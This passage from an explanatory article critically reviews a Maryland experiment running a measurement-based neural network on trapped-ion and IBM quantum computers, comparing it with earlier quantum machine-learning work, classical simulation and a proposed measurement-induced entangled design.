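The fall to 10% is harder to explain with these figures. Five pairs contain ten gates, so their combined error on any two qubits would be at most about 20%. That should leave many neurons with the right value. Either this small network is very sensitive to errors, or the inserted gates performed worse than those in the other experiment. A rate of 10% on one image isn't enough to show that all ten digits were equally likely, although the team calls the result random.

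IBM's processors withstood the two-qubit gates better, and accuracy even improved slightly as the team added more gates. The team writes that this was "not consistent with our intuition or simulations". If readout errors already dominated, a few more gate errors might make little difference, which would explain a flat result but not a rise. The rise could be due to chance. With ten passes per setting, for example, a machine with a true success rate of 20% would score 40% or more in about one test in eight.

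### Whether IBM's software could have removed the gates

Another possibility is that some of the inserted gates never reached IBM's processors. IBM Quantum's *Transpiler* describes how the company's software rewrites a circuit to fit a particular device or to make it more efficient. A gate followed immediately by its inverse is an obvious candidate for removal, because deleting both saves time without changing the intended result.

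IBM Quantum's *Set transpiler optimization level* lists four settings, from 0 to 3. Level 0 does no optimization and is usually used for testing hardware. Level 1 includes InverseCancellation, a step that cancels specified back-to-back gates that are each other's inverses, according to the documentation for Qiskit, IBM's open-source programming software. A record of a software change on Coveralls (2023), a site that tracks software tests, already describes adding common two-qubit gates to this step at level 1.

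If the team ran the two-qubit test at level 1 or above without marking the gates to be kept, the software could have deleted them. Every version of the circuit would then have been nearly identical, and the small rise would have been ordinary variation between runs. This would explain both parts of the puzzling result.

The single-qubit test is evidence against the removal of gates in the other test. Level 1 also simplifies sequences of single-qubit gates, so the same settings would probably have removed those pairs too. Accuracy would then have stayed roughly constant, but it fell almost steadily. The team may have used different settings for the two tests, but the preprint doesn't state them, so the removal is only a possibility. The compiled circuits would show whether it happened, because they list the gates the processor received.

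### The likeness to stochastic resonance

On the trapped-ion computer, accuracy on a borderline image rose with a little added noise and fell with more. This resembles stochastic resonance, in which noise makes a weak signal easier to detect.

Suppose a detector responds only to inputs above 1, and a signal switches between 0 and 0.8. Without noise, the detector never responds. Random noise sometimes pushes the input above 1, more often when the signal is at 0.8. The table gives the chance of a response when the noise follows a bell curve.

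| Typical size of the noise | Response with the signal at 0.8 | Response with the signal at 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 0% | 2.3 points |
| 0.5 | 34.5% | 2.3% | 32.2 points |
| 1 | 42.1% | 15.9% | 26.2 points |
| 5 | 48.4% | 42.1% | 6.3 points |

The detector is most useful at an intermediate noise level. With too much noise, it responds almost equally often whether the signal is there or not.

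Because measurement is random, repeated passes through the Maryland network can recover information about the size of a neuron's sum, which the sign rule discards. Device noise can't do this directly, because it doesn't depend on the size of the sum. When the noise flips a neuron, it shifts every weighted sum that the neuron feeds into, but a neuron in the next layer changes value only if its sum crosses zero. This happens easily when the sum is near zero, but usually not when it is large.

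The comparison explains how noise can help, but not whether it will help with a particular image. In the example, a real signal is present for the detector to pick up, and the team chose image 6929 for its response to randomness. If the network classifies an image correctly by only a small margin, the same noise could lead to the wrong digit.

### Using noise to find ambiguous images

Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues propose using noisy quantum networks to flag ambiguous data. A user would run the same image several times at *a* = 0 and mark it for checking if the answers differed. They note that people can easily see which MNIST digits are unclear, but can't do so as easily with more complex data.

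The method's usefulness would depend on the machine. The ion machine's success rate on image 6929 was 10%. If every failed pass gave the same wrong digit, ten passes would all agree in about 35% of attempts, and the user would miss the problem. At a 50% success rate, the ten passes would almost always disagree. A noisier machine would be more likely to flag this image, but also more likely to raise false alarms about clear ones. The method would still miss errors on images that a network consistently misreads with no close alternative.

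Ordinary software can look for ambiguity without a quantum computer. The network's output layer gives each digit a score, and a small gap between the top two scores suggests the image is ambiguous. A program can also count the hidden neurons with weighted sums near zero, or simulate random flips at a rate the user chooses. Researchers would need to compare the proposal with these methods on many images, checking how many of the flagged images the network had misread. The evidence so far is one borderline image and an unspecified number of clear ones.

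### Using the network to compare quantum computers

The team also suggests using the network as a benchmark, which could, for example, count the inserted gate pairs needed to reduce the network's accuracy. They make what they call a "loose comparison" of the machines using the results at *a* = 0, since more frequent errors should produce more right answers on the borderline image.

An established alternative is randomized benchmarking. An experimenter applies a random sequence of gates, followed by one that should return the qubit to its starting state, and measures how often it does. Repeating this with sequences of different lengths gives a curve:

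chance of returning = *Ap<sup>m</sup>* + *B*

Here *m* is the number of gates, and *p* describes how quickly the chance falls as the sequence gets longer. For a single qubit, the average error per gate is (1 − *p*)/2, so *p* = 0.998 means an error of 0.1%. Preparation and readout errors affect *A* and *B* but not *p*, so the experimenter can separate them from gate errors. Randomizing the gates also prevents a systematic error from cancelling itself, as it can when a gate is followed by its inverse. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Noise in Quantum Machine Learning*, note that errors averaged over many such sequences often behave like depolarizing noise, a simple model in which the qubit's state gradually becomes random.

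The Maryland network doesn't separate the sources of error, and its score can be ambiguous. An ion machine scored 10% on a borderline image with no added gates, and the laser-controlled ions also scored 10% after the team inserted five pairs of two-qubit gates. The same score can therefore come from a machine with few errors or one with many. The score also depends on the chosen image and the trained weights, so two laboratories would have to use the same ones to compare results.

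A network test has the advantage of including readout errors and the passing of results between layers, so it reflects how well a machine runs this type of program. Counting the neurons that break the sign rule at *a* = 0 would make better use of the same data than counting correct digits. The number of these neurons rises steadily with the error rate as long as errors are fairly rare, and the experimenters could list it separately for each qubit and layer.

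### Whether noise helps quantum machine learning

UMD Physics quotes Linke as saying that imprecise operations can "further boost the neural net performance" if the resulting randomness isn't too large. In the paper, Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues are more cautious, saying that benefits during inference "may be accidental or task-specific". They expect a more systematic advantage from training a network with a small amount of device noise.

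Their caution is justified. The ion machine gave the right digit for image 6929 in 10% of passes at *a* = 0. If the other 90% all gave the same wrong digit, the right digit would win or tie a ten-pass vote less than 0.2% of the time, so device noise would almost never change the final answer. At IBM's 50%, the vote would be close to a coin toss.

Noise can improve accuracy on borderline images but cause errors on others. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of images are borderline and noise raises their single-pass accuracy from zero to 50%. Overall accuracy would rise by 5 percentage points, but the gain would disappear if the same noise made the network misread the other images in 5.6% of passes. Voting across passes would correct most of those misreadings, so the final effect depends on how many images the network reads correctly in more than half of its passes.

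Several studies have found that noise during training can help. Zhu and colleagues cite Kuzmin, Somogyi and colleagues (2025), who tuned the noise strength like any other training setting and improved a quantum network's performance on clinical predictions by up to 8%. They also cite Liu, Wilde and colleagues (2025), who showed that random noise can help an algorithm escape from poor solutions.

Zhu and colleagues simulated 55 quantum networks that predicted an electronic property of small molecules and differed only in their random starting values. They compared training without noise to training at three noise levels. With each network at its best noise level, 36% improved by more than 2%, 15% got worse by more than 2%, and the rest changed little. Networks that performed poorly without noise tended to gain the most.

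These figures probably overstate the benefit. Choosing the best of three noisy results for each network favours noise, because training runs vary partly by chance. Networks that did badly the first time would also tend to do better on another attempt, with or without noise. The noise came from a formula that shrank the circuit's outputs and added random numbers, not from a simulation of individual gate errors. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may not be specific to quantum noise.

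They also tested whether the improvement came from better weights. They took weights trained with noise from three of the networks that had benefited and ran them without noise, in four combinations of network and noise level. The advantage stayed the same in one combination and shrank in the other three, which suggests that the weights in those three had partly adapted to noise. The Maryland team did the reverse, training its network without device noise and then running it on noisy machines.

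Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the benefits of noise during training in *A Theory of Finite-Noise Optima and Generalization in Quantum Machine Learning*. They simulated a four-qubit model that predicted the progression of diabetes from two clinical measurements, using a dataset of 442 patients. With all four types of noise they tried, the model fitted its training data less well as noise increased, but its error on new data fell before rising again.

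The theory uses the chance that two runs of a circuit contain the same number of errors. This chance is 100% without noise and about 31% when runs average one error each. As it falls, the model becomes less able to fit accidental details of the training data, which reduces overfitting. Noise also weakens the useful signal, and at some point this loss outweighs the benefit of reduced overfitting.

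Zhang and colleagues also added random disturbances to the model's settings during training. This helped when the existing noise was below the best level, but it couldn't undo noise that was already too high. In the Maryland single-qubit test, added noise similarly helped on the ion machine but not on IBM's processors. The cause can't be the same, because the Maryland weights were already fixed.

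Noise can make some kinds of quantum learning worse. The review *Non-variational supervised quantum kernel methods* (2026) describes research that found this effect in models that classify data by measuring similarities between quantum states. Noise can push the measured similarities towards a single value, which makes different inputs hard to tell apart.

In 2025, Barney and colleagues simulated a weak-measurement design in which every neuron had the same chance of a wrong value. This is the closest the Maryland group has come to training with device noise. The design reduced overfitting in a large network trained on few images, but according to Zhang and colleagues' theory, the benefit shrinks as the training set grows and can disappear. Training the 16-neuron network with realistic device errors on all 60,000 images might therefore make it more tolerant of a noisy machine without making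 it more accurate than the same network on a perfect one.

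## Earlier and current neural networks on quantum hardware

Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues write in the preprint that, to their knowledge, they were the first to compare different kinds of quantum hardware running neural networks that classify images. UMD Physics makes a much broader claim, calling neural networks on quantum computers "unexplored territory".

The broader claim is wrong, because physicists ran an artificial neuron on a quantum computer in 2018 and a small network in 2019. Norbert Linke, one of the Maryland authors, also helped train a quantum model on an ion trap at the same university in 2019. The preprint cites three earlier papers on networks that ran on quantum hardware. Whether the narrower claim holds depends on what the earlier experiments did.

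### A neuron and a small network on IBM processors

In the Maryland network, an ordinary computer calculates each weighted sum and a qubit supplies only the neuron's value. In *An Artificial Neuron Implemented on an Actual Quantum Processor* (2018), Tacchino, Macchiavello and colleagues had qubits calculate the weighted sum as well.

Their neuron took in black-and-white images of two by two pixels. Each pixel and each weight was +1 or −1. Two qubits in superposition have four components (00, 01, 10 and 11), one for each pixel, and the pixel's value sets the sign of its component. More gates apply the weights and transfer the result to a third qubit, which the machine measures:

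chance of measuring 1 = (sum of pixel × weight, divided by 4)²

If all four pixels match the weights, the chance is 100%. With three matches the sum is 2, so the chance is 25%, and with two matches the chance is zero. Because the sum is squared, an image that mismatches at every pixel also gives 100%, so the neuron responds the same way to a pattern and its negative.

The team tested all 256 combinations of images and weights on IBM's five-qubit Tenerife processor. With the more efficient of two circuit designs, the measured probability was above 75% when it should have been 100%, and below 30% otherwise.

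This way of storing an image needs few qubits. The state of ten qubits has 1,024 components, enough for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. But the number of steps to load the image can grow in proportion to the number of pixels, so using fewer qubits doesn't necessarily save time.

A neural network also needs a nonlinear step, one that does more than multiply and add, because otherwise several layers could do no more than one. Quantum gates act linearly on a qubit's state, so a network on quantum hardware has to get its nonlinearity elsewhere. The Tacchino neuron gets it from measurement, as the Maryland neurons do.

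Tacchino, Barkoutsos and colleagues (2019), in *Quantum implementation of an artificial feed-forward neural network*, connected three of these neurons to recognize straight lines in the same tiny images. One hidden neuron responded to vertical lines and the other to horizontal lines. The output neuron responded when exactly one of them gave a 1. If the hidden neurons give a 1 with chances *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>:

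chance of a positive output = *p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) + (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>

For a vertical line, the two hidden neurons have a 100% and a 0% chance of activating, so the output is always positive. For the eight images with an odd number of black pixels, both hidden neurons have a 25% chance, and the output is positive 37.5% of the time. For the other four images without a line, the output is never positive. A threshold of 50% therefore separates the four images with lines from the other 12.

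The team built this network in two ways on IBM's 20-qubit Poughkeepsie processor. In the first, the machine measures the hidden neurons and the results set the operation on the output neuron, much as in the Maryland design. The team ran each neuron separately and combined the measured probabilities with a formula. In the second, seven qubits, typically entangled, ran the whole network at once, and the machine measured only the output neuron. Both versions classified all 16 images correctly.

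The first version is the closest precedent for the Maryland network, but it had two hidden neurons instead of 48, and the researchers chose its weights themselves rather than training it.

### Training on the Maryland ion trap

Linke and his colleagues trained a quantum model on hardware in 2019, according to the Joint Quantum Institute's *Hybrid Device among First to Meld Quantum and Conventional Computing* (2019). Their model generated images instead of classifying them. The target was "bars and stripes", a set of four-pixel images with vertical or horizontal blocks of colour.

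Four ions served as the qubits, one for each pixel. The team started with a random sequence of laser pulses and measured the ions. An ordinary computer compared the results with the target images and calculated changes to the pulses. The team repeated this cycle until the output settled on the right set of images or failed to.

Success depended on the optimization method the ordinary computer used as well as on the ions. Particle swarm optimization worked when every ion could interact with every other, but failed when three of the ions could interact only with the fourth. Bayesian optimization worked in both cases and took about half as long.

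The model was a sequence of adjustable gates, not a network of layered neurons, so it isn't a direct forerunner of the design that Galitski's group proposed in 2025. But the team adjusted the earlier model using measurements from the quantum machine itself, which the later experiment didn't do.

### All ten digits on eight ions

Quantum computers had classified MNIST digits before the Maryland network did. In *Nearest Centroid Classification on a Trapped Ion Quantum Computer*, Johri, Debnath and colleagues (2020) classified all ten digits using eight qubits of an 11-qubit IonQ machine. They described this as the first ten-way classification on a quantum computer.

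Theirs was a nearest-centroid classifier, not a neural network. An ordinary computer first reduced each image from 784 numbers to eight, then averaged the training examples of each digit to get a typical example, or centroid. The ion machine estimated how close a new image was to each centroid, and the classifier chose the digit with the nearest one.

To make the estimate, the machine encoded the image in eight qubits, using a superposition of states in which exactly one qubit was 1. It then ran the centroid's loading circuit in reverse. If the image's values were proportional to the centroid's, the 1 always ended up in the first qubit. The less alike they were, the less often this happened.

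The circuit had 30 two-qubit gates, each about 96% accurate, so only about 29% of runs would have been free of gate errors. But a correct run always ends with exactly one of the eight qubits in state 1, so the team could discard any run that ended differently.

The machine correctly classified about 77.5% of 200 images of all ten digits, practically the same as the ordinary version of the method. Each pairing of an image with a centroid required 1,000 runs, or two million in total. With only the digits 0 and 1, the machine classified all 40 images correctly, one more than the ordinary version.

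This test of digit classification on trapped ions was larger than the Maryland team's, which used only selected images. It also had a clear benchmark, since the ordinary computer used the same method on the same reduced images. Its accuracy isn't directly comparable with the Maryland network's, because that network took in the full images and the two teams tested different samples.

### A network with feedback during the computation

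*Realization of a quantum neural network using repeat-until-success circuits* (Moreira, Guerreschi and colleagues, 2022) describes a network built from four superconducting qubits: two inputs, one output and one helper. The network had no hidden layer. It learned logical rules that turn two bits into one, such as XOR, which gives 1 when the two inputs differ.

In this design, the inputs and weights set an angle *θ*, and the output qubit turns by a different angle:

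rotation of the output qubit = 2 arctan(tan²(*θ*/2))

The formula changes an angle of 60 degrees to about 37, leaves 90 unchanged, and changes 120 to about 143. It pushes the qubit towards 0 or 180 degrees, making its state more definite, much as an ordinary neuron's activation function does.

The circuit produces this rotation only some of the time. Measuring the helper qubit shows whether it worked. If it didn't, the output qubit has turned by 90 degrees in the opposite direction, whatever the inputs were, so the controller can undo the turn and try again. On a perfect machine, each attempt has at least a 50% chance of success, so the circuit needs at most two attempts on average.

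The controller has to react while the other qubits still hold their states. The whole feedback loop took 980 nanoseconds, about 3% of the shortest time that any of the qubits reliably held its state. The Maryland network doesn't need this speed because no quantum state has to last from one layer to the next.

Moreira and colleagues trained the network on the processor, averaging 10,000 runs at each setting of its two weights and one offset. They presented all four possible inputs at once in a superposition. Training took about 50 steps for the rule NAND. The network learned all 16 possible rules, though hardware errors made its answers imperfect. Even on error-free hardware, its answers would be wrong about 3% of the time for eight of the rules, because the activation function isn't a sharp step.

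### IonQ's 2026 study of clinical data

Training on quantum hardware becomes slow as circuits grow. A program can't work backwards through a quantum circuit as it does through an ordinary network, so it usually reruns the circuit with each angle shifted by fixed amounts and compares the results. *Scalable On-Hardware Training of Quantum Neural Networks* (Mathur, Barkoutsos and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train with fewer circuits and tests it on IonQ's Forte Enterprise.

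The 16-qubit circuit had 32 trainable gates in four layers of eight. The gates in a layer act on separate pairs of qubits, so the team could shift all eight angles together and still work out the gradient for each one. Each update of the whole network therefore needed 16 different circuits instead of 128. With 128 qubits, it would need 28 instead of 1,792. Each circuit still has to run many times to give a reliable average.

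The team also trained only part of the network on the ion machine. It first trained two eight-qubit halves in simulation, then held their 24 gates fixed and joined the halves with a final layer of eight gates, which it trained using measurements on the ions. The abstract's description of models "trained directly" on the ion machine therefore applies to a quarter of the quantum gates.

The circuit sat in the middle of a larger network, between ordinary layers of 128 neurons. The task was to fill in missing values in MIMIC-III, a database of anonymized intensive care records. The researchers deleted 30% of the entries at random, filled the gaps, and used the completed data to train a separate program to predict whether patients survived.

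They measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that a program ranks a random patient from one group above a random patient from the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the average over repeated runs.

| Method of filling gaps | Average AUC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No missing data | 0.7606 | 0.0016 |
| Deep MICE (ordinary neural network) | 0.7176 | 0.0041 |
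| Hybrid with 16 qubits | 0.7147 | 0.0108 |
| MICE (linear) | 0.7143 | 0.0006 |
| Hybrid with 32 qubits | 0.7132 | 0.0161 |
| MissForest (decision trees) | 0.7127 | 0.0018 |
| Column average | 0.7020 | 0.0007 |

The 16-qubit hybrid roughly matched the best ordinary method, scoring 0.0029 lower, about a quarter of the hybrid's standard deviation. But the quantum circuit had little opportunity to make a difference, because the hybrid filled in only one column of the data, the one that mattered most for predicting survival, and MissForest filled in the rest. Using the hybrid instead of MissForest for that column raised the average by only 0.0020.

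Mathur and colleagues also write that the hybrid models varied less between runs. The 16-qubit model did vary less than an ordinary network whose middle layers had 16 neurons each, but its standard deviation was more than twice that of Deep MICE, their main benchmark.

They found no significant difference between training the circuit on the ion machine and training it in simulation, with or without simulated noise. An ordinary computer ran all three trained models for the test, so the comparison shows only that hardware noise didn't spoil the last stage of training, not how well the ion machine would run the finished 16-qubit model.

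In the 32-qubit experiment, the team instead trained the final layer in an approximate simulation, then ran the finished circuit on the ions. The results were similar to those of an ordinary network with 32 neurons in each middle layer. Ordinary networks did best on this task with 128 neurons per layer, and the team conjectures that a quantum circuit would need about 128 qubits to match them.

### A quantum adapter in a language model

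In *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters* (2026), Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues added a quantum step to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Most of the team works at Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company. The team left the original model unchanged and trained 6,144 additional parameters on ordinary computers.

The quantum step, called an adapter, sits in one of the model's 32 layers. For each token (a word or part of a word), it processes 4,096 numbers:

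1. The ordinary computer splits the numbers into 1,024 groups of four.
2. Each group sets the state of two qubits, with one number for each of the state's four components.
3. A trained two-qubit operation mixes the four components.
4. The machine measures the pair 8,192 times. The square roots of the result frequencies give the sizes of four new numbers, and the ordinary computer gives each one the sign of the original.

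The mixing step is equivalent to multiplying four numbers by a four-by-four table of weights. An ordinary computer can do this for all 1,024 groups with 16,384 multiplications, which takes a tiny fraction of a second. IBM's 156-qubit processor took just over three minutes for the first token and about four hours and 24 minutes for a full sequence.

The adapter lowered the model's perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia text by 1.4%, from 8.877 to 8.752. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The team calculated these figures on ordinary computers because running so much text on the quantum processor would have been too expensive. With simulated hardware errors, the perplexity was 8.759.

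Aizpurua and colleagues used the quantum processor to confirm that the adapted model correctly answered two exam questions that the original got wrong. They chose these questions as examples of success. On the whole exam, the adapted model scored 69.5% and the original 69.3%.

An ordinary adapter without the quantum restrictions reduced the perplexity further, to 8.585, but it had about 2,700 times as many parameters. The team's tests on SmolLM2, a much smaller language model that they had compressed, provide a fairer comparison. With four-by-four blocks throughout, the ordinary adapters reached a perplexity of 34.23 and the quantum-compatible ones 34.68, compared with 35.31 without adapters. The ordinary version still had more than twice as many parameters, so the quantum restrictions made the adapter smaller but somewhat less effective.

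The improvement therefore came from a small set of trained weights that can run on either kind of computer. The team acknowledges that ordinary computers can simulate its two-qubit circuits and presents the hardware runs as a demonstration of feasibility. Larger blocks worked better in error-free simulations, but at the error rates of IBM's processor, blocks of three or more qubits produced incoherent output.

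### What the Maryland team did first

None of these experiments ran the same network on both trapped ions and superconducting circuits, so none contradicts the claim by Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues to have made the first such comparison for image classification. Linke and colleagues had already published a general comparison of the two technologies in 2017, which Johri and colleagues cite. The Maryland comparison is narrow because the ion trap ran only selected images.

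The width parameter is a more distinctive contribution because it lets researchers compare the network directly with an ordinary version of itself. Mathur and colleagues, by contrast, replaced ordinary layers with a quantum circuit that worked quite differently.

In the table, the baseline is the ordinary method or calculation that each team used to judge its results.

| Experiment | Where training ran | Entangled qubits | Source of nonlinearity | Baseline |
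|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacchino and colleagues, 2018 | No training; the team tested every set of weights | Yes, for some images and weights | Measuring a helper qubit | Exact calculation |
| Tacchino and colleagues, 2019 | No training; the team chose the weights | Yes, across the network in the seven-qubit version | Measuring the hidden neurons, or ignoring their final states | Noiseless simulation |
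| Joint Quantum Institute, 2019 | Ion trap, guided by an ordinary computer | Yes | Measuring the final state | Target set of images; no rival ordinary model reported |
| Johri and colleagues, 2020 | Ordinary computer | Yes | Measured probabilities and choice of the nearest centroid | Same method on an ordinary computer |
| Moreira and colleagues, 2022 | Superconducting processor | Yes | Repeat-until-success rotation | Ideal and noisy simulations |
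| Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues, 2025 preprint | Simulation | No, except when adding noise | Measuring every hidden neuron | Same network at *a* = 0 |
| Mathur and colleagues, 2026 | Simulation, with the last layer of the 16-qubit circuit on the ion machine | Yes | Ordinary layers, and rotation angles set by the data | Deep MICE, other standard methods and ordinary networks of equal width |
| Aizpurua and colleagues, 2026 | Ordinary computers | Yes, within each pair | Discarding signs and restoring those of the inputs, plus the language model's own layers | Original model and unrestricted adapters |

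## What an ordinary computer can reproduce, and what entanglement would change

An ordinary computer can run the basic Maryland network exactly. The program follows the same steps as the experiment, but draws a random number where the quantum machine would rotate and measure a qubit. For each hidden neuron, the program does the following:

1. Calculate the weighted sum and φ<sub>a</sub>, as in the experiment.
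2. Use the sine formula to find the neuron's chance of being +1.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
4. Set the neuron to +1 if the number is below that chance, and to −1 otherwise.

For the example neuron with a 79.4% chance of +1, a draw of 0.312 gives +1 and a draw of 0.871 gives −1.

The image determines the probabilities for all 16 neurons in the first layer. Because the qubits don't interact, any pattern of +1s and −1s in that layer has the same probability on a perfect quantum machine as in the program. That pattern determines the probabilities for the next layer, where the same reasoning applies. Any sequence of 48 hidden values therefore has the same probability in both versions, and so does each predicted digit.

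The two versions differ only in where the randomness comes from. Quantum mechanics gives no way to predict the result of an individual measurement, while a program usually generates its random numbers from a starting value by a fixed rule. But the network depends only on the odds, which a good random number generator reproduces.

A larger version of the network would not give the quantum machine an advantage either. In the experiment, an ordinary computer calculates every weighted sum, so the qubits save it only from drawing 48 random numbers per pass. With 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer, the network would have about 2.8 million weights, and the ordinary computer would still do all the multiplication.

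Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues agree that ordinary computers can always simulate a network that measures every qubit in every layer. Real machines also add noise, but a programmer can imitate much of it by flipping neurons at the machine's error rates.

### Two meanings of "quantum advantage"

The "quantum advantage" that Barney and colleagues reported in 2025 was an advantage only over the same network at *a* = 0. An ordinary program that draws random numbers has the same advantage, since the researchers used one to obtain the result.

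To show the stronger kind of advantage, over any ordinary computer, researchers would have to compare the quantum network with the best of all ordinary methods for the task, including those that use randomness, because the network at *a* = 0 is too weak a baseline.

Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues use the stronger sense in the preprint's abstract, writing that scaled-up versions of such networks "may prove classically non-simulable". More qubits alone wouldn't achieve this. The design also needs entanglement and partial measurement, as they explain later in the preprint.

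In the journal abstract, Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues no longer express hope for a near-term advantage. The new wording is safer because a network can be hard to simulate without being useful. Vicinanza (2026), in *Why this 98-qubit quantum computer is a big deal*, makes this point about Helios, a trapped-ion machine built by Quantinuum. Helios can run random circuits that would be extremely difficult to simulate, but running them doesn't by itself solve a problem in medicine or engineering.

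### The case for starting with a simple network

Barney and colleagues call their networks a "starting point" for learning how quantum resources might help. At *a* = 0, researchers can check a machine against known answers. They can then add quantum features, which make the results harder to predict, one at a time to see what each contributes.

The group lists possible additions, including storing data in superpositions of many qubits, using quantum algorithms to reduce the loss, and training on data from quantum experiments. Lakhdar-Hamina told UMD Physics that machine learning may be one of the rare areas where a quantum advantage exists.

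The basic network would also be a useful control in the team's planned study of entanglement. It already has measurement randomness, so if an entangled network of similar size did better, randomness alone would be less likely to explain the improvement. Comparing the entangled network only with the *a* = 0 network would not separate the effects of randomness and entanglement.

### Why the next design measures only some qubits

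Without measurements, a circuit lacks the nonlinear step that a neural network needs, no matter how many layers the circuit has. A rotation of 30 degrees followed by one of 24 degrees about the same axis is a rotation of 54 degrees, and larger circuits also reduce to a single operation.

Measuring every qubit provides the nonlinearity but destroys any entanglement. Describing a general state of 16 qubits takes 65,536 numbers, one for each combination of 0s and 1s, but 16 bits are enough once every qubit has been measured.

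Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues call entangled circuits with partial mid-circuit measurement "the only alternative". Results from the measured qubits control the next layer, while the unmeasured qubits can carry entanglement forward.

Both parts of this argument have exceptions. Mathur and colleagues, for example, put a quantum circuit between ordinary neural layers, which supply nonlinearity without any mid-circuit measurement. And measuring every qubit makes simulation easy only if few gates come between measurements. A long sequence of entangling gates can produce a state too complex to simulate, even if the machine measures every qubit at the end. This is why the random circuits on Helios are hard to simulate. The basic Maryland network applies only one rotation to each qubit between measurements.

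### The measurement-induced network

The March 2026 design by Argyle and colleagues uses partial measurement. Its qubits form a line, and one pass works as follows:

1. Every qubit starts in state 0.
2. An ordinary computer calculates weighted sums of the input values, adds a trained constant to each, and uses φ<sub>a</sub> to convert the totals into gate angles.
3. The quantum machine applies two-qubit gates to neighbouring pairs: qubits 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on.
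4. The machine measures each qubit with probability *p*.
5. The ordinary computer records each result as +1 or −1, enters 0 for each unmeasured qubit, and calculates the angles for the next layer.
6. The next gates act on qubits 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. The pairings continue to alternate, so entanglement can spread along the line.
7. After the last layer, the ordinary computer multiplies the final results by a set of output weights.

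At *p* = 1, the machine measures every qubit after each layer. At *p* = 0, it measures none, so the circuit has no results to pass on. The researchers can keep the same measured positions throughout or choose new ones for each pass.

The circuit is adaptive because measurement results are used to set the gate angles in the next layer. If a qubit gives −1 instead of +1, many of those angles can change, including those of gates on distant qubits. The unmeasured qubits keep their quantum states during this step.

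### How REINFORCE finds a gradient

To train this network with REINFORCE, the program calculates a score for each pass, the rate at which the logarithm of the probability of the observed results changes as a weight rises. It then averages:

gradient = average of [score × (cost − baseline)]

The cost measures how bad the pass's output was. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average.

In an invented example, a neuron has a 79.4% chance of outputting +1, and raising one weight increases that chance at a rate of 0.1. The loss is 0 if the neuron outputs +1 and 1 if it outputs −1, so the true gradient is −0.1.

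| Result | Chance | Cost | Score | Score × cost | Score × (cost − 0.794) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 79.4% | 0 | 0.126 | 0 | −0.1 |
| −1 | 20.6% | 1 | −0.485 | −0.485 | −0.1 |

Without a baseline, a single pass gives an estimate of 0 or −0.485. The average of these estimates is right, but the program needs many passes to find it. With the best baseline, 0.794, every pass gives exactly −0.1. In a network with many measurements, a baseline can't remove all the variation, so the program still has to average many passes.

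### The digit test

In the simulated digit test by Argyle and colleagues, the network had 64 qubits and two hidden layers. It lost little accuracy until *p* fell to around 0.1, where the machine would measure only six or seven qubits in each layer. Changing the measurement positions for each pass made no difference.

The researchers conclude that the network holds redundant information. Some of this comes from the type of gate they used. Each pair starts as 00, and these gates can turn it only into a combination of 00 and 11. The two qubits in a pair must therefore give the same result if the machine measures both after the first layer. At *p* = 0.5, the machine measures at least one of them 75% of the time, which is enough to reveal the pair's shared result.

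It is also unclear which images the reported accuracy was measured on. The text describes a validation rate "on the training set", but the listed settings include 10,000 test images.

The test shows that the network can learn with partial measurement, but not that entanglement makes it more accurate. Argyle and colleagues don't report a comparison with an unentangled network of the same size. That comparison would matter because this network also relies heavily on ordinary weights. If each gate angle has its own set of weights, the network has about 163,000 weights, 92% of which connect the image to the first layer of gates.

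### The 36-spin problem

The team also used the network to search for the lowest-energy state of a Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass, a model magnet in which every spin interacts with every other. Its energy formula is the one physicists use when they treat neurons as spins, but with random couplings in place of trained weights.

A positive coupling favours equal spins and a negative one favours opposite spins, but there may be no arrangement of spins that satisfies every coupling. For example, if spins A and B should match, and B and C should match, but A and C should differ, any arrangement violates at least one of these conditions.

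With 36 spins, there are 630 pairs and about 69 billion arrangements. The simulated network used 100 qubits and four hidden layers, with half the qubits measured on average. Its output for each spin was the probability that the spin was +1. Training raised the probability of low-energy arrangements.

Argyle and colleagues report that the energy converged smoothly. They tested one set of random couplings and compared the result with an exact solution from ordinary optimization software. The problem becomes very hard in the worst case as the number of spins grows, but at this size the quantum network could not show an advantage over an ordinary computer.

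They also tested the design on two mathematical functions with many local minima. In ten dimensions, the network moved towards the lowest point of each.

### Why matchgates are easy to simulate

All these simulations used matchgates, a restricted type of two-qubit gate. A matchgate can mix 00 with 11, and 01 with 10, but it can't mix states across these pairs. It has six adjustable angles, compared with 15 for a general two-qubit gate.

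Matchgates can create entanglement, but when they act only on neighbouring qubits in a line, the system is mathematically equivalent to a set of non-interacting fermions, the class of particles that includes electrons. A program then needs only a table of 2*N* by 2*N* numbers to describe *N* qubits.

For 64 qubits, the table has 16,384 entries, while a general 64-qubit state would need about 18 billion billion numbers. The program applies each matchgate by updating the table through matrix multiplication. To simulate measuring a qubit, it reads the probability of a result from one entry, draws a random result and updates the table. The table can still describe the system after a qubit is measured, so the program can also simulate partial measurement.

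The restriction also removes a useful feature of the basic design, because the team can't turn the simulated version back into the original Maryland network. The general network of Argyle and colleagues can become an ordinary binary one only with single-qubit rotations that aren't matchgates.

The digit network wouldn't have been hard to simulate even with general gates, because it had only two layers. Each qubit's output depends on at most four neighbouring qubits, so an ordinary computer can work through the line a few qubits at a time. Simulation becomes much harder with more layers. Argyle and colleagues don't expect their shallow networks to behave like deep ones, and they plan to build a deep version with general gates.

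### Vanishing gradients

Deep quantum circuits are often hard to train because of barren plateaus, regions where the loss barely changes when the program adjusts the angles. In these regions, the typical gradient shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows.

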